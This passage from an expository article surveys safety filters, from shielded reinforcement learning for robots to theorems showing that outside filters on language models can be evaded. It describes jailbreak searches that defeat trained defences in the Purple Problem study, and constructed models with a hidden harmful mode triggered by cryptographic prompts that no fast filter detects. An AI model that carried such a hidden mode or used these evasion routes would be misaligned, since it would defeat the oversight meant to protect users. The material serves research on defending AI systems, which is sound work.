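They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter uses the learned estimate to decide whether to accept an action. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car comes to a near standstill without a violation. This filter is valid even if the fallback is poor, because a stationary car is safe in both tasks.

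The comparison included two methods without a filter. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected penalty for violations. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm, merely ended the episode after each violation. The filtered policies also used SAC. Each method ran five times with different random seeds.

No violations occurred with the rollout-based filter in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in its learned estimate, but fewer than occurred with CPO or plain SAC. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the final returns of the other methods. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the rest. CPO needed far more training to catch up in the Goal task, and its return stayed below that of the rollout-based policy in the Circle task.

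The violation count and training budget cover only the task policy, which trained for 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. The fallback had already trained for two million steps in the simulator. So the results show that a policy can learn safely and well once a filter exists, but the gain in learning speed doesn't account for the training needed to make the filter.

The experiment also lacked a policy trained without the filter and then placed behind it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *FAITH*, using another version of the circling task. A policy trained through their learned filter earned an average return of 19.20, while one trained without accounting for the filter earned 8.96. The filter may account for some of the gap, because it learned from data gathered during the same training and was slightly less safe in the second case. A new policy trained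 behind the finished filter from the first case earned 18.46, so one filter can work with several policies if each trains with it.

A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues matches the theorem's assumptions more closely. A point moves along a line and must stay within distance 1 of the centre, but the reward is highest at distance 2, so following the reward always leads out of the safe region. With an exact filter, the trained policy scored −219.40, nearly matching the best safe controller's −219.37. With their learned filter, it scored −220.64 when training accounted for the filter and −230.45 when it did not.

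Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering areas that represent people. With the filter, the robot stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% for an unfiltered robot, and achieved 97% of the unfiltered robot's return. The researchers stress that the theorem does not cover their learned filter.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

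In a contest, a policy trained with its filter might become predictable, and an opponent could exploit that. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a player who breaks a safety rule loses at once. A policy's exploitability is the difference between what perfect play would guarantee and what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy, so both policies have zero exploitability.

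Each player now needs a set of states in which it can stay safe whatever the opponent does, and a filter that is perfect for that set. Wu and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, run through the same filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players are restricted to safe policies. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game. The filter would leave them unchanged, so the player would gain just as much there, and the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium.

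The theorem leaves open how well such a policy does against an opponent that takes unsafe risks. It also covers only opponents that act in the world, not hostile proposals, because the proposals still come from a policy that has learned to work with the filter.

The researchers tested the method with simulated four-legged robots in a touchdown game. Each robot tries to be the first to reach the line at the other end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. It loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players with the filter in place.

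Four of the eight baselines were policies trained without a filter. One was trained by ending each episode at a violation, one by subtracting a penalty for violations, and two (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian) by enforcing a budget for violations. The other four were the same policies with the new filter added only at deployment. The table gives average win rates in the touchdown game and in a second game with an attacker and a defender.

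| Training method | Touchdown, no filter | Touchdown, filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

In the touchdown game, adding the filter late made the baselines safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the best baseline's win rate by 22 points without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines never learned to work with the filter. In some situations they kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's frequent interventions made them play worse.

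The strongest opponent in the touchdown tournament had a net win rate (its share of wins minus its share of losses) of 0.11 against the policy trained with the filter. The strongest opponents of the baselines had net win rates of 0.54 to 0.75. These figures measure exploitability only by the nine methods in the tournament, so an opponent trained to beat the policy might find more weaknesses. The policy trained with the learned filter still broke a safety rule in 10% of touchdown games.

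In hardware tests against a human, the robot trained with the filter reached the line in seven of ten attacks and held the human off in seven of ten defences. It avoided violations in eight of the attacks and nine of the defences. The best baseline succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but with ten trials per role, the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. The robot trained with CPO committed no violations while defending, but it never stopped the human.

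### Real filters leave less alone

Computing a perfect filter is hard even for small systems. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) includes a game in which a player must hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. The method divides all combinations of the ball's height and speed into small cells and discards those that contain a failure. It then discards every cell from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to discard. The remaining cells form the safe region.

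A rigorous calculation of where the ball can go took 41 hours with 3.6 million cells. The same calculation with coarser time steps wrongly classed the starting state as unsafe. Simulating a few sample points per cell instead took 19 minutes, and the resulting filter allowed no failures in a million test episodes, but a version with larger cells and fewer sample points allowed a failure. The test agent chose its actions at random, so the test offers much less assurance against a proposer that searches for gaps in the filter.

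Many practical filters avoid this calculation by relying on a known backup manoeuvre, such as driving to a safe parking place. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three designs by the states in which each leaves the original controller alone:

- Backup CBF uses control barrier functions to keep the system in states from which the backup manoeuvre would work. It changes the proposed action as little as this allows.
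- Model predictive shielding simulates the controller for one short interval and then the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path is unsafe, it starts the backup at once.
- Gatekeeper simulates the same kind of path but tries many switching times, and lets the controller continue if any of them works.

Gatekeeper's search includes the single switching time that model predictive shielding checks, so gatekeeper leaves the controller's actions unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper also leaves them unchanged wherever Backup CBF does, except possibly at the edge of the region where Backup CBF is inactive.

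They tested the designs in a hallway where an obstacle as wide as the passage repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is to drive into a side pocket, where the robot can hide. On the way to the goal, the robot may reach a point where it can no longer return to the pocket in time but could safely carry on. A filter that checks only for an early return will block such a route. In a second test, a car drove along a five-lane highway.

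| Filter | Controller left alone in the hallway | Robot reached the goal | Controller left alone on the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% of the time |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The controllers in these tests did not learn. Training could teach a policy to choose routes that its filter permits, but training with the filter in place cannot help if the filter blocks every route to the goal.

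Gatekeeper's advantage comes from predicting the controller's behaviour up to ten seconds ahead in the hallway and six seconds ahead on the highway. Once it has found a safe switching time, it can let the controller run for a while without a new search. If the controller departs from the predicted behaviour, the earlier check no longer applies. To be robust against an adversarial controller, such a filter would have to compare each proposal with the prediction or repeat the check. All three designs also depend on the quality of the backup manoeuvre and on the model of the system.

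### Unsafe starts, slow learning and missing filters

An episode may begin in a state from which nothing can guarantee safety. Such starting states are easy to avoid in simulation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) draw random starting states and discard any for which their filter cannot find a safe plan.

After deployment, nobody can discard a bad situation this way. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm when it finds no safe one. When they pushed the simulated humanoid hard, it learned to fall away from the protected area. It stayed out of that area in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without a filter, but its return fell from 123 to 80.

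The optimality result describes the end of training and gives no limit on how long training takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) identified an obstacle they call action aliasing. A filter that picks the nearest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same correction, so they all earn the same reward. The rewards then don't show which proposals are closer to being safe, and the learning algorithm gets no signal to move toward them. In an illustration with a quadrotor, the policy still proposed an unsafe action after 50 updates, and the corrected action was not the best safe one.

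A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. In theory this leaves the best return unchanged, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. In practice the penalty's weight affects the result, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a trained policy may still propose unsafe actions. In their tests with a small drone, training with the filter and the penalty gave smoother flight and better tracking than adding the filter after training.

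The filter must also stay in place after training, because the best policy can include unsafe proposals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes this requirement for a filter that the learner has no information about. If unsafe proposals aren't penalized, a policy loses no reward by proposing an unsafe action that the filter replaces with the best safe one.

Training with a filter can make a policy more dangerous when it runs without one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the researchers ran the current policies for 1,000 games without a filter at regular points during training. Policies trained with a filter performed worse and broke the safety rules more often than policies trained without one. Replacing the filter with a stricter one may also reduce performance, for example if the new filter blocks the bridge that the delivery robot has learned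 to use.

### What a new or hostile proposer breaks

If the company buys a different policy for its delivery robot, the first part of the theorem, safe learning, still holds. It covers every sequence of proposals, so a perfect filter keeps the robot in Ω\* whatever the new policy proposes. The optimality result no longer applies, because it covers only policies that are nearly optimal in the filtered process. The new policy may never have been trained with this filter, and it may propose the shortcut every time.

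When a cooperative policy is new to an existing filter, the remedy is to train it further behind that filter. This requires access to the policy and a reward that measures what the company wants. A company that can only send requests to another firm's model may have neither.

A hostile proposer does not try to earn the reward, so training gives no assurance about what it will propose later. The proof of optimality still works if "max" becomes "min" in both equations, and it then shows that the worst return a proposer can cause behind a perfect filter equals that of the worst safe policy. Suppose the delivery robot could also drive in circles until its battery is empty, which endangers nobody but costs the company 3. A perfect filter must pass this proposal because it is safe. The return is then −3, which is worse than the 0 from a filter that always stops the robot.

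## Proofs that an outside filter cannot always be both robust and useful

Unlike the delivery robot's filter, which could always identify safe proposals, a filter for a language model may lack the time or information to do so. Some researchers have used this difficulty to prove that, under stated assumptions, a filter that passes the harmless items must also pass harmful ones. How much these proofs rule out depends on which filters and properties they cover.

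### Harmful prompts that look harmless

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) first consider filters that screen prompts before a language model receives them. Here the user is the proposer, and a prompt is harmful if it leads the model to a harmful output. The filter's designer doesn't trust the model and can't access its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but can test prompts on it while developing the filter. The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability.

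The proofs rest on an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability. Let *G* be a source of harmless prompts and *G*′ a source of harmful ones. The two are indistinguishable to filters of a given speed if every such filter *F* satisfies

| Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*′] − Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*] | ≤ δ

for some tiny δ. Suppose δ is 1%. A filter that accepts 99% of the harmless prompts then accepts at least 98% of the harmful ones, and a filter that blocks 99% of the harmful prompts blocks at least 98% of the harmless ones. The total variation distance between the two sources may still be close to 1, because that distance counts every difference, including those that no fast program can find.

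The main theorem starts from any model *M* and any sufficiently varied source *G* of harmless prompts. It proves that there exist a modified model *M*′ and an adversarial source *G*′, about as fast as *G*, such that:

- *M*′ behaves exactly like *M* on almost every prompt from *G*;
- prompts from *G*′ make *M*′ produce almost the same outputs that *M* would give to openly harmful prompts;
- no filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can distinguish *G*′ from *G*.

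The last part assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes at least a set amount of computation, even with many processors working in parallel. The 2025 proof uses a puzzle based on products of two large primes.

A single model *M*′ defeats every filter of the permitted speed, so a designer can't respond with a cleverer filter that is just as fast. But the theorem only shows that such models exist, not that any commercial model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues describe the behaviour of *M*′ as contrived.

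They give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. First, an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample refutes the general claim. Second, contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Current attacks are easier to catch. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), at least one filter could detect nearly all the tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

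The theorem covers only filters that are "much faster" than the model in an exact sense. If *t* sets the model's running time, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than *t*<sup>ε</sup>, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and *t* were a trillion steps, the filter would have well under a million steps. A filter that always takes a tenth of the model's time is too slow for the theorem to cover. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that most filter models are far smaller than the models they guard. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters. The theorem is therefore relevant as a warning, but it doesn't settle whether any particular filter of that size must fail.

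The harmless prompts must also be varied. If the company's staff could only choose from 30 harmless questions, the filter could store those questions and reject everything else. It would then be robust, and useful to anyone asking one of the 30.

### Stronger filters and filters that edit

Giving the filter more time doesn't help if the attacker and the model can cooperate. Ball and colleagues prove further versions of the result for filters that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers usually treat anything slower as infeasible. One version assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them.

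| What the filter does | Running time that the theorem allows the filter | Assumption | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Screens prompts | Any polynomial | One-way functions | Secret key shared by attacker and model |
| Screens prompts | Any polynomial | Public-key encryption | Model's public key, known to attacker and filter |
| Screens outputs | Can exceed the model's | Time-lock puzzles | None |
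| Edits prompts | Any polynomial | A watermark that survives the edits | Secret key shared by attacker and model |

The last row covers mitigation, where the filter may change a prompt instead of rejecting it. The designer specifies which edits are permitted, such as those that preserve the prompt's meaning. The theorem holds if a suitable watermark exists. A watermark is a mark that an AI company puts into generated text so that it can later prove where the text came from. The watermark must survive every permitted edit, and no efficient program can be able to detect it without the key.

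If such a watermark exists, some model and some source of harmful prompts defeat every polynomial-time filter of this kind. With overwhelming probability, the filter either rejects the prompt or passes on an edited version that still leads to harm. The filter can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, so it can reject them only by rejecting harmless prompts at nearly the same rate.

How much the theorem rules out depends on which edits the filter may make. It doesn't restrict a filter that may delete the whole text and write something else, because no watermark survives that. The theorem is about edits to prompts, but in some other settings a filter can provably repair a model's outputs.

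### Harm that no efficient check recognises

The database filter works on outputs, as do most of the filters described so far. An output filter has an advantage over a prompt filter because it can examine both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

They represent harm by a function *H* that gives each output a number, with 0 for a benign output and higher numbers for greater harm. Neither the model nor the filter can consult *H* while running. One can think of *H* as the consequences that would follow if somebody acted on the output. The theorem then reads: for every model *M* with sufficiently varied outputs and every measure *H*, there exist a model *M*′ and a measure *H*′ such that

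- *M*′ can produce outputs that are about as harmful under *H*′ as the outputs of *M* on harmful prompts are under *H*;
- *H*′ and *H* agree on almost all ordinary outputs of *M*;
- no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs of *M*′ from ordinary outputs of *M*.

*M*′ runs about as fast as *M*. The two measures agree on ordinary outputs, so a designer who learned what harm is from examples of those outputs could not tell which was the true one.

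The theorem concerns a specially chosen measure of harm as well as a specially chosen model. It doesn't prove that a given property, such as "the query only reads data", is impossible to check, and it can't apply to a property that is easy to check. Suppose a fast program *C* correctly decides whether an output satisfies the property. A filter could run *C*, release the output if it passes and abstain otherwise. This filter would be robust and would never change a permitted output. No such *C* can exist for the harm in the theorem, because it would efficiently distinguish the harmful outputs from the ordinary ones, which the theorem proves is impossible.

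Ball and colleagues accept this point. They write that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine, and that their result concerns the other cases. Their example is a complex business plan for cutting costs that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Whether the plan would harm those clients may depend on events that no program can predict.

Many properties lie between these extremes. No program can decide for every SQL query and every stored function whether the query will alter a record, but a filter can allow only SELECT statements that call no functions outside an approved list. This stricter property is easy to check and guarantees that the query won't alter a record, so the filter is robust. But the filter also blocks some harmless queries, and how many depends on the agent.

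### The Purple Problem

An older paper, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), tested what happens when the property is perfectly clear. A defence must define which outputs are unsafe and then enforce that definition. The researchers made the first task trivial by declaring an output unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They then asked three small language models questions that invite the word, such as what colour results from mixing red and blue.

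Without a defence, the models avoided the word in 11% to 15% of their answers. The best training method raised this rate to 100% on ordinary questions, but it fell to 3.5% or less when the researchers searched for prompts that would defeat the trained models. Further training against such prompts restored the rate to 100%, but a new search against the retrained models cut it to between 0% and 8.7%. Defences that processed the prompt also failed once the attacker took them into account.

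Output filtering was the only defence that withstood the attacks. It searches the answer for one word, so how the attacker got the model to write that word doesn't matter. The models are old and small, but this argument applies equally to a stronger model.

The experiment also shows how such a filter can make a model less useful. One of the undefended models, Vicuna, used the word in 89.1% of its answers, so a filter that blocked them would have left most of these questions unanswered. The trained version of Vicuna avoided the word on all ordinary questions, so only hostile prompts would have triggered the same filter. Training and filtering complement each other here, as they did for the robots.

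A perfect definition is rare, however. When asked about red and blue paint, one trained model answered that the mixture was a colour "intermediate between the two". That answer obeys the rule, so if the purpose had been to keep the colour secret, the filter would have enforced the rule and still failed. Kim and his co-authors found that simple output filters nearly solved the safety benchmarks of the time, in some cases cutting toxic text by over 90%, because those benchmarks used simple definitions of harm. They also found severe flaws in the definitions. An attacker can exploit any output that is harmful but safe by the definition, and better enforcement doesn't prevent this.

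### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

Ball and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from their theorems. They picture a powerful, untrusted AI as a brain in a vat that supplies the intelligence, while separate filters judge what goes in and what comes out. In their view, this arrangement can't make an AI system safe, because a filter that judges harm reliably would need abilities like those of the system it judges.

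They contrast this conclusion with a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. As Ball and colleagues describe it, a "Scientist AI" would explain the world by weighing hypotheses by their probability, without taking actions or pursuing goals. It could help with research and serve as a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Bengio's group hopes such a system would be trustworthy because it would have no goals to be deceptive about.

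One suggestion is to have a Scientist AI propose experiments and a more powerful one assess whether they are safe. Ball and colleagues reply that, by their output theorem, even the more powerful system may miss dangerous proposals. They also ask why a Scientist AI would need a second AI to check it if, as someone might object, it would never behave like the malicious model in the theorem.

Another use is to screen what reaches a more capable agent, and Ball and colleagues apply the prompt theorems to this case. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must match the intelligence of the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues answer that anyone who had such a guardrail could use it to do the work and wouldn't need the untrusted agent. They add that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out, so a system that never acts could not judge it.

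These objections are weaker than the theorems. A second system can catch honest mistakes even if the first isn't deceptive. A guardrail as intelligent as the agent might still not replace it, since the guardrail is trusted because it doesn't act or pursue goals, and the company may need a system that does. Judging can also be much easier than producing. In Sha's sorting example, a simple pass through the list was enough to check the output of a program that nobody could verify. The argument that a judge must be as capable as the proposer is strongest for harms that no efficient check recognises, but even there the theorems prove only that detection fails for some models.

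The theorems also do not show that moving judgment inside the model would work. *M*′ has a harmful mode of its own, so its designer could hardly rely on its judgment. Access to the weights would not help the filter in the main prompt theorem, because the filter fails for lack of time even if its designer has studied the weights of *M*′ in full. An auditor with the weights might still discover the harmful mode and refuse to approve the model. In the versions with a key, access matters more directly, because a filter that had the model's secret key could recognise the harmful prompts.

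The 2026 abstract drops the sentence about intelligence and judgment but keeps the claim that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. Ball and colleagues now emphasize resources more, arguing that a developer can't expect a filter to make a model safe if the filter gets much less computing power than the model. They also conclude that government auditors should have access to model weights. Both conclusions are easier to defend than the general claim about intelligence because they follow from what the filter lacks in the proofs.

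### Filters that rewrite prompts smoothly

A different argument needs no cryptography. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let *X* be the space of prompts, and let *f*(*x*) be the risk of prompt *x*. A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold τ. They want three things from the wrapper:

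- **Continuity:** similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt.

Completeness corresponds to robustness, and utility preservation to a strict form of transparency. Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper has all three if the risk *f* is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space is connected, meaning that it is in one piece. (It must also satisfy a mild technical condition, which holds wherever distances are defined.)

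The simplest case shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let the risk be *f*(*x*) = *x*, and let τ = 0.5. Utility preservation gives *D*(0.49) = 0.49, *D*(0.499) = 0.499, and so on. These prompts approach 0.5, so by continuity their rewrites must approach *D*(0.5). But the rewrites equal the prompts, which approach 0.5. Therefore

*D*(0.5) = lim<sub>*x*→0.5, *x*<0.5</sub> *D*(*x*) = lim<sub>*x*→0.5, *x*<0.5</sub> *x* = 0.5.

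The risk after rewriting is then exactly 0.5, which isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

The general proof follows the same steps. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, which contains all its limit points. In a connected space, the safe prompts must have a limit point outside the safe region. The wrapper therefore leaves that point unchanged too, and its risk is exactly τ. Randomised rewriting has the same problem if the average risk after rewriting varies continuously and equals the original risk on safe prompts, because the average is then still τ at some prompt on the edge of the safe region. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so any dispute is about whether the assumptions fit real filters.

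In the example, the wrapper fails only at one point, where the risk equals the threshold. If that level of risk is acceptable, the failure is harmless, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The wrapper *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never lets the risk exceed 0.5. A designer who needs the risk to stay strictly below 0.5 can use min(*x*, 0.4) instead, which slightly changes the safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5.

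Allowing a margin doesn't always make a continuous wrapper possible. Suppose the prompts fill a disc of radius 2 and the unsafe ones form a disc of radius 1 at its center. No continuous wrapper can leave every prompt beyond radius 1.1 unchanged and also move every prompt out of the unsafe disc. Such a wrapper would give a continuous map from a disc onto its rim that keeps each point on the rim fixed, and a classical theorem of topology rules that out. The robot in the second section faced a similar difficulty, because the hole in the safe region made stuck points unavoidable for continuous motion.

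Software doesn't have to be continuous. A filter that passes every prompt with risk below 0.5 and replaces all others with one fixed safe prompt is discontinuous, but it preserves utility and is complete. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover discontinuous defences, filters on outputs, classifiers that may reject a prompt, or human review.

Real prompts are also separate strings of characters, which don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of risk scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the prompt at which the wrapper then fails may lie between the real ones, where no user can send it. They therefore also prove that, on a finite set, a wrapper that preserves utility and is complete must map two different prompts to the same one. This is much less of a problem. For example, a database filter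 that replaces every DELETE with "SELECT 1" maps many queries to the same one without affecting legitimate reads. It does lose the record of the attack, so the company should log the original queries before the filter changes them.

### When a whole region stays unsafe

Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger theorem, in which the wrapper fails on a whole region of prompts. It requires a distance between prompts and two limits on how quickly things change. The wrapper may stretch distances by at most a factor of *K*. The number ℓ is the largest change in risk, per unit of distance, between a prompt and its rewrite. Let *z* be a prompt at the edge of the safe region that the wrapper leaves unchanged. The theorem states that every prompt *x* with

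*f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1) · dist(*x*, *z*)

remains above the threshold after rewriting. If there is at least one such prompt, these prompts fill a region of positive size.

The wrapper leaves *z* unchanged, so its rewrite of *x* lies at most *K* · dist(*x*, *z*) from *z*. The wrapper therefore moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1) · dist(*x*, *z*), which can lower the risk by at most ℓ · (*K* + 1) · dist(*x*, *z*). If the risk at *x* exceeds the threshold by more than that, the wrapper can't bring it down to the threshold.

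Such prompts exist if, in some direction from *z*, the risk rises with a slope greater than ℓ(*K* + 1). *K* is at least 1 because the wrapper preserves distances between safe prompts, so this slope must be more than twice ℓ. The risk must therefore rise much faster in some direction than it changes along the wrapper's moves. In the one-dimensional example, the risk changes at the rate 1 in every direction, so any wrapper that changes a prompt has ℓ = 1, and the unsafe region in the theorem is empty.

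To show that the condition can hold in practice, Bhatt and colleagues used risk scores for the model Llama-3-8B on a map whose axes are how indirectly a prompt asks for something unsafe and how strongly it appeals to authority. They estimated a maximum slope of about 5 and, for a hypothetical wrapper that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, ℓ ≈ 1 and *K* = 1. Since 5 is greater than 2, the condition appears to hold. But this wrapper by definition leaves no prompt above the threshold, while the theorem would imply from these estimates that some remain there, so the three estimates can't all be right for that wrapper. The theorem still stands, but this calculation gives no evidence that it applies to a real defence.

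### Evidence that an attacker can copy

So far, the property has depended on the output or the prompt, but it can also depend on who is asking. An explanation of a software vulnerability may help a security engineer fix it and a criminal exploit it. If both send the same request, even a filter with unlimited computing power cannot tell which of them sent it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes two ways current safeguards fail: over-refusal, which denies help to legitimate users, and under-refusal, which lets attackers assemble harmful knowledge from answers to questions that each look ordinary. Greater resistance to jailbreaks doesn't solve the second problem, because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

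*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu, 2026) considers safeguards that decide whether to answer before anyone uses the answer, based on the request, the conversation so far and whatever else the user presents. If an attacker can copy all this evidence, any safeguard that still gives legitimate users useful answers lets the attacker obtain at least a certain amount of help in the worst case. The paper derives the exact minimum for its model and concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist.

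A small calculation shows where such a floor comes from. Let *e* be the evidence that a user presents, and let *p*(*e*) be the probability that the safeguard answers. The share of legitimate requests that get an answer is

*U* = E[*p*(*e*)],

averaged over the evidence that legitimate users present. An attacker who imitates a randomly chosen legitimate user also gets an answer with probability *U*. One who finds the most convincing evidence gets max *p*(*e*), which is at least *U*. So a safeguard that answers 90% of legitimate requests helps a capable attacker at least 90% of the time. A safeguard that answered everybody with probability 90%, regardless of the evidence, would achieve exactly this floor. In this simple model, all the effort spent on reading the context can't improve on a random choice in the worst case.

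Requiring evidence that is hard to copy can lower the floor on attacker success. Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu propose adding a trusted credential to existing safeguards. Suppose 95% of legitimate users hold one and an attacker has a 2% chance of obtaining one. A safeguard that answers only holders then serves 95% of legitimate users and helps the attacker 2% of the time. If credentials were easier to steal or buy, and an attacker could obtain one 40% of the time, the safeguard would help the attacker 40% of the time. In this example, the floor disappears only if no attacker can ever obtain a credential.

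A credential must also predict what people will do with the answers, because a verified engineer could still misuse them. Requiring one gives up open access, so the 5% of legitimate users without a credential get no answers.

The bound doesn't apply to properties that depend only on the output. The database filter can enforce "the query only reads data" without identifying who asked the question. If the company adds a rule that only the payroll department may read salaries, the filter needs the user's login as well as the text of the query.

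## Releasing an answer only when independent models agree

Ball and colleagues' theorems apply to filters that must accept nearly all harmless items. A filter that may abstain on unfamiliar items does not have to meet this condition, and it can limit harm even when it cannot recognise harm. However, it sometimes gives no answer.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a machine is safe to run when a sensor reading lies between two limits that nobody knows. Engineers have found it safe at readings of 3 and 7 and unsafe at 1 and 9. A classifier can then label readings from 3 to 7 as safe, and readings of 1 or below and 9 or above as unsafe. It can't tell from the data whether a reading of 2 is safe, because the lower limit could be 1.5 or 2.5. If it guesses wrong, an adversary can cause repeated mistakes by sending a reading of 2 every time. A classifier that abstains between 1 and 3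 and between 7 and 9 makes no mistakes, whatever readings arrive.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a general theorem. The learner receives *n* labelled training examples from a distribution *P* and *n* unlabelled test examples from any other distribution *Q*. The true rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible the class is. For intervals on a line, *d* is 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting classifier satisfies

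errors on *Q* ≤ 2ε and abstentions on *P* ≤ ε, where ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

For intervals, with a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 1.5%. The classifier then mislabels at most about 3% of examples from *Q* and abstains on at most 1.5% of examples from *P*.

The theorem limits abstentions only on the familiar distribution, because an adversary could send only readings between 1 and 3. On *Q*, the abstention rate can be higher by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which was 0.78 for the company's two database agents. A classifier that abstained on 1.5% of the old agent's queries might abstain on up to 79.5% of the new agent's.

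The algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier *h*. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many test examples, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the test examples. The true rule is one of the candidates, so the algorithm can't stop while *h* mislabels more than that share. Abstentions on *P* stay rare because the algorithm never abstains on a training example. A version of the theorem holds even if the adversary inspects *h* before choosing the test examples.

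Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of the new method on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 almost identical copies of it. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on familiar letters and 76.78% on the adversarial test set. It had learned when to abstain without using test examples, so it could not detect the cluster of copies. With a suitable threshold, the new method kept both errors on the test set and abstentions on familiar letters low.

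A safety filter often has to decide on each proposal as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. This is a serious obstacle because such guarantees provably require unlabelled test examples, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes. The class of rules must also contain one close to the true rule. If even the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below about 3.5%.

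### The copyright algorithm

Nobody knows a simple class of rules that contains the true boundary between safe and unsafe text. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) avoid needing such a class by comparing two models. They split the training data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. For every work, one of the two models was not trained on it and could reproduce it only by coincidence.

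Let *q*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) and *q*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) be the probabilities that the models give to an output *y*. The combined model uses

*p*(*y*) = min{*q*<sub>1</sub>(*y*), *q*<sub>2</sub>(*y*)} / Δ, where Δ = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> min{*q*<sub>1</sub>(*y*), *q*<sub>2</sub>(*y*)}.

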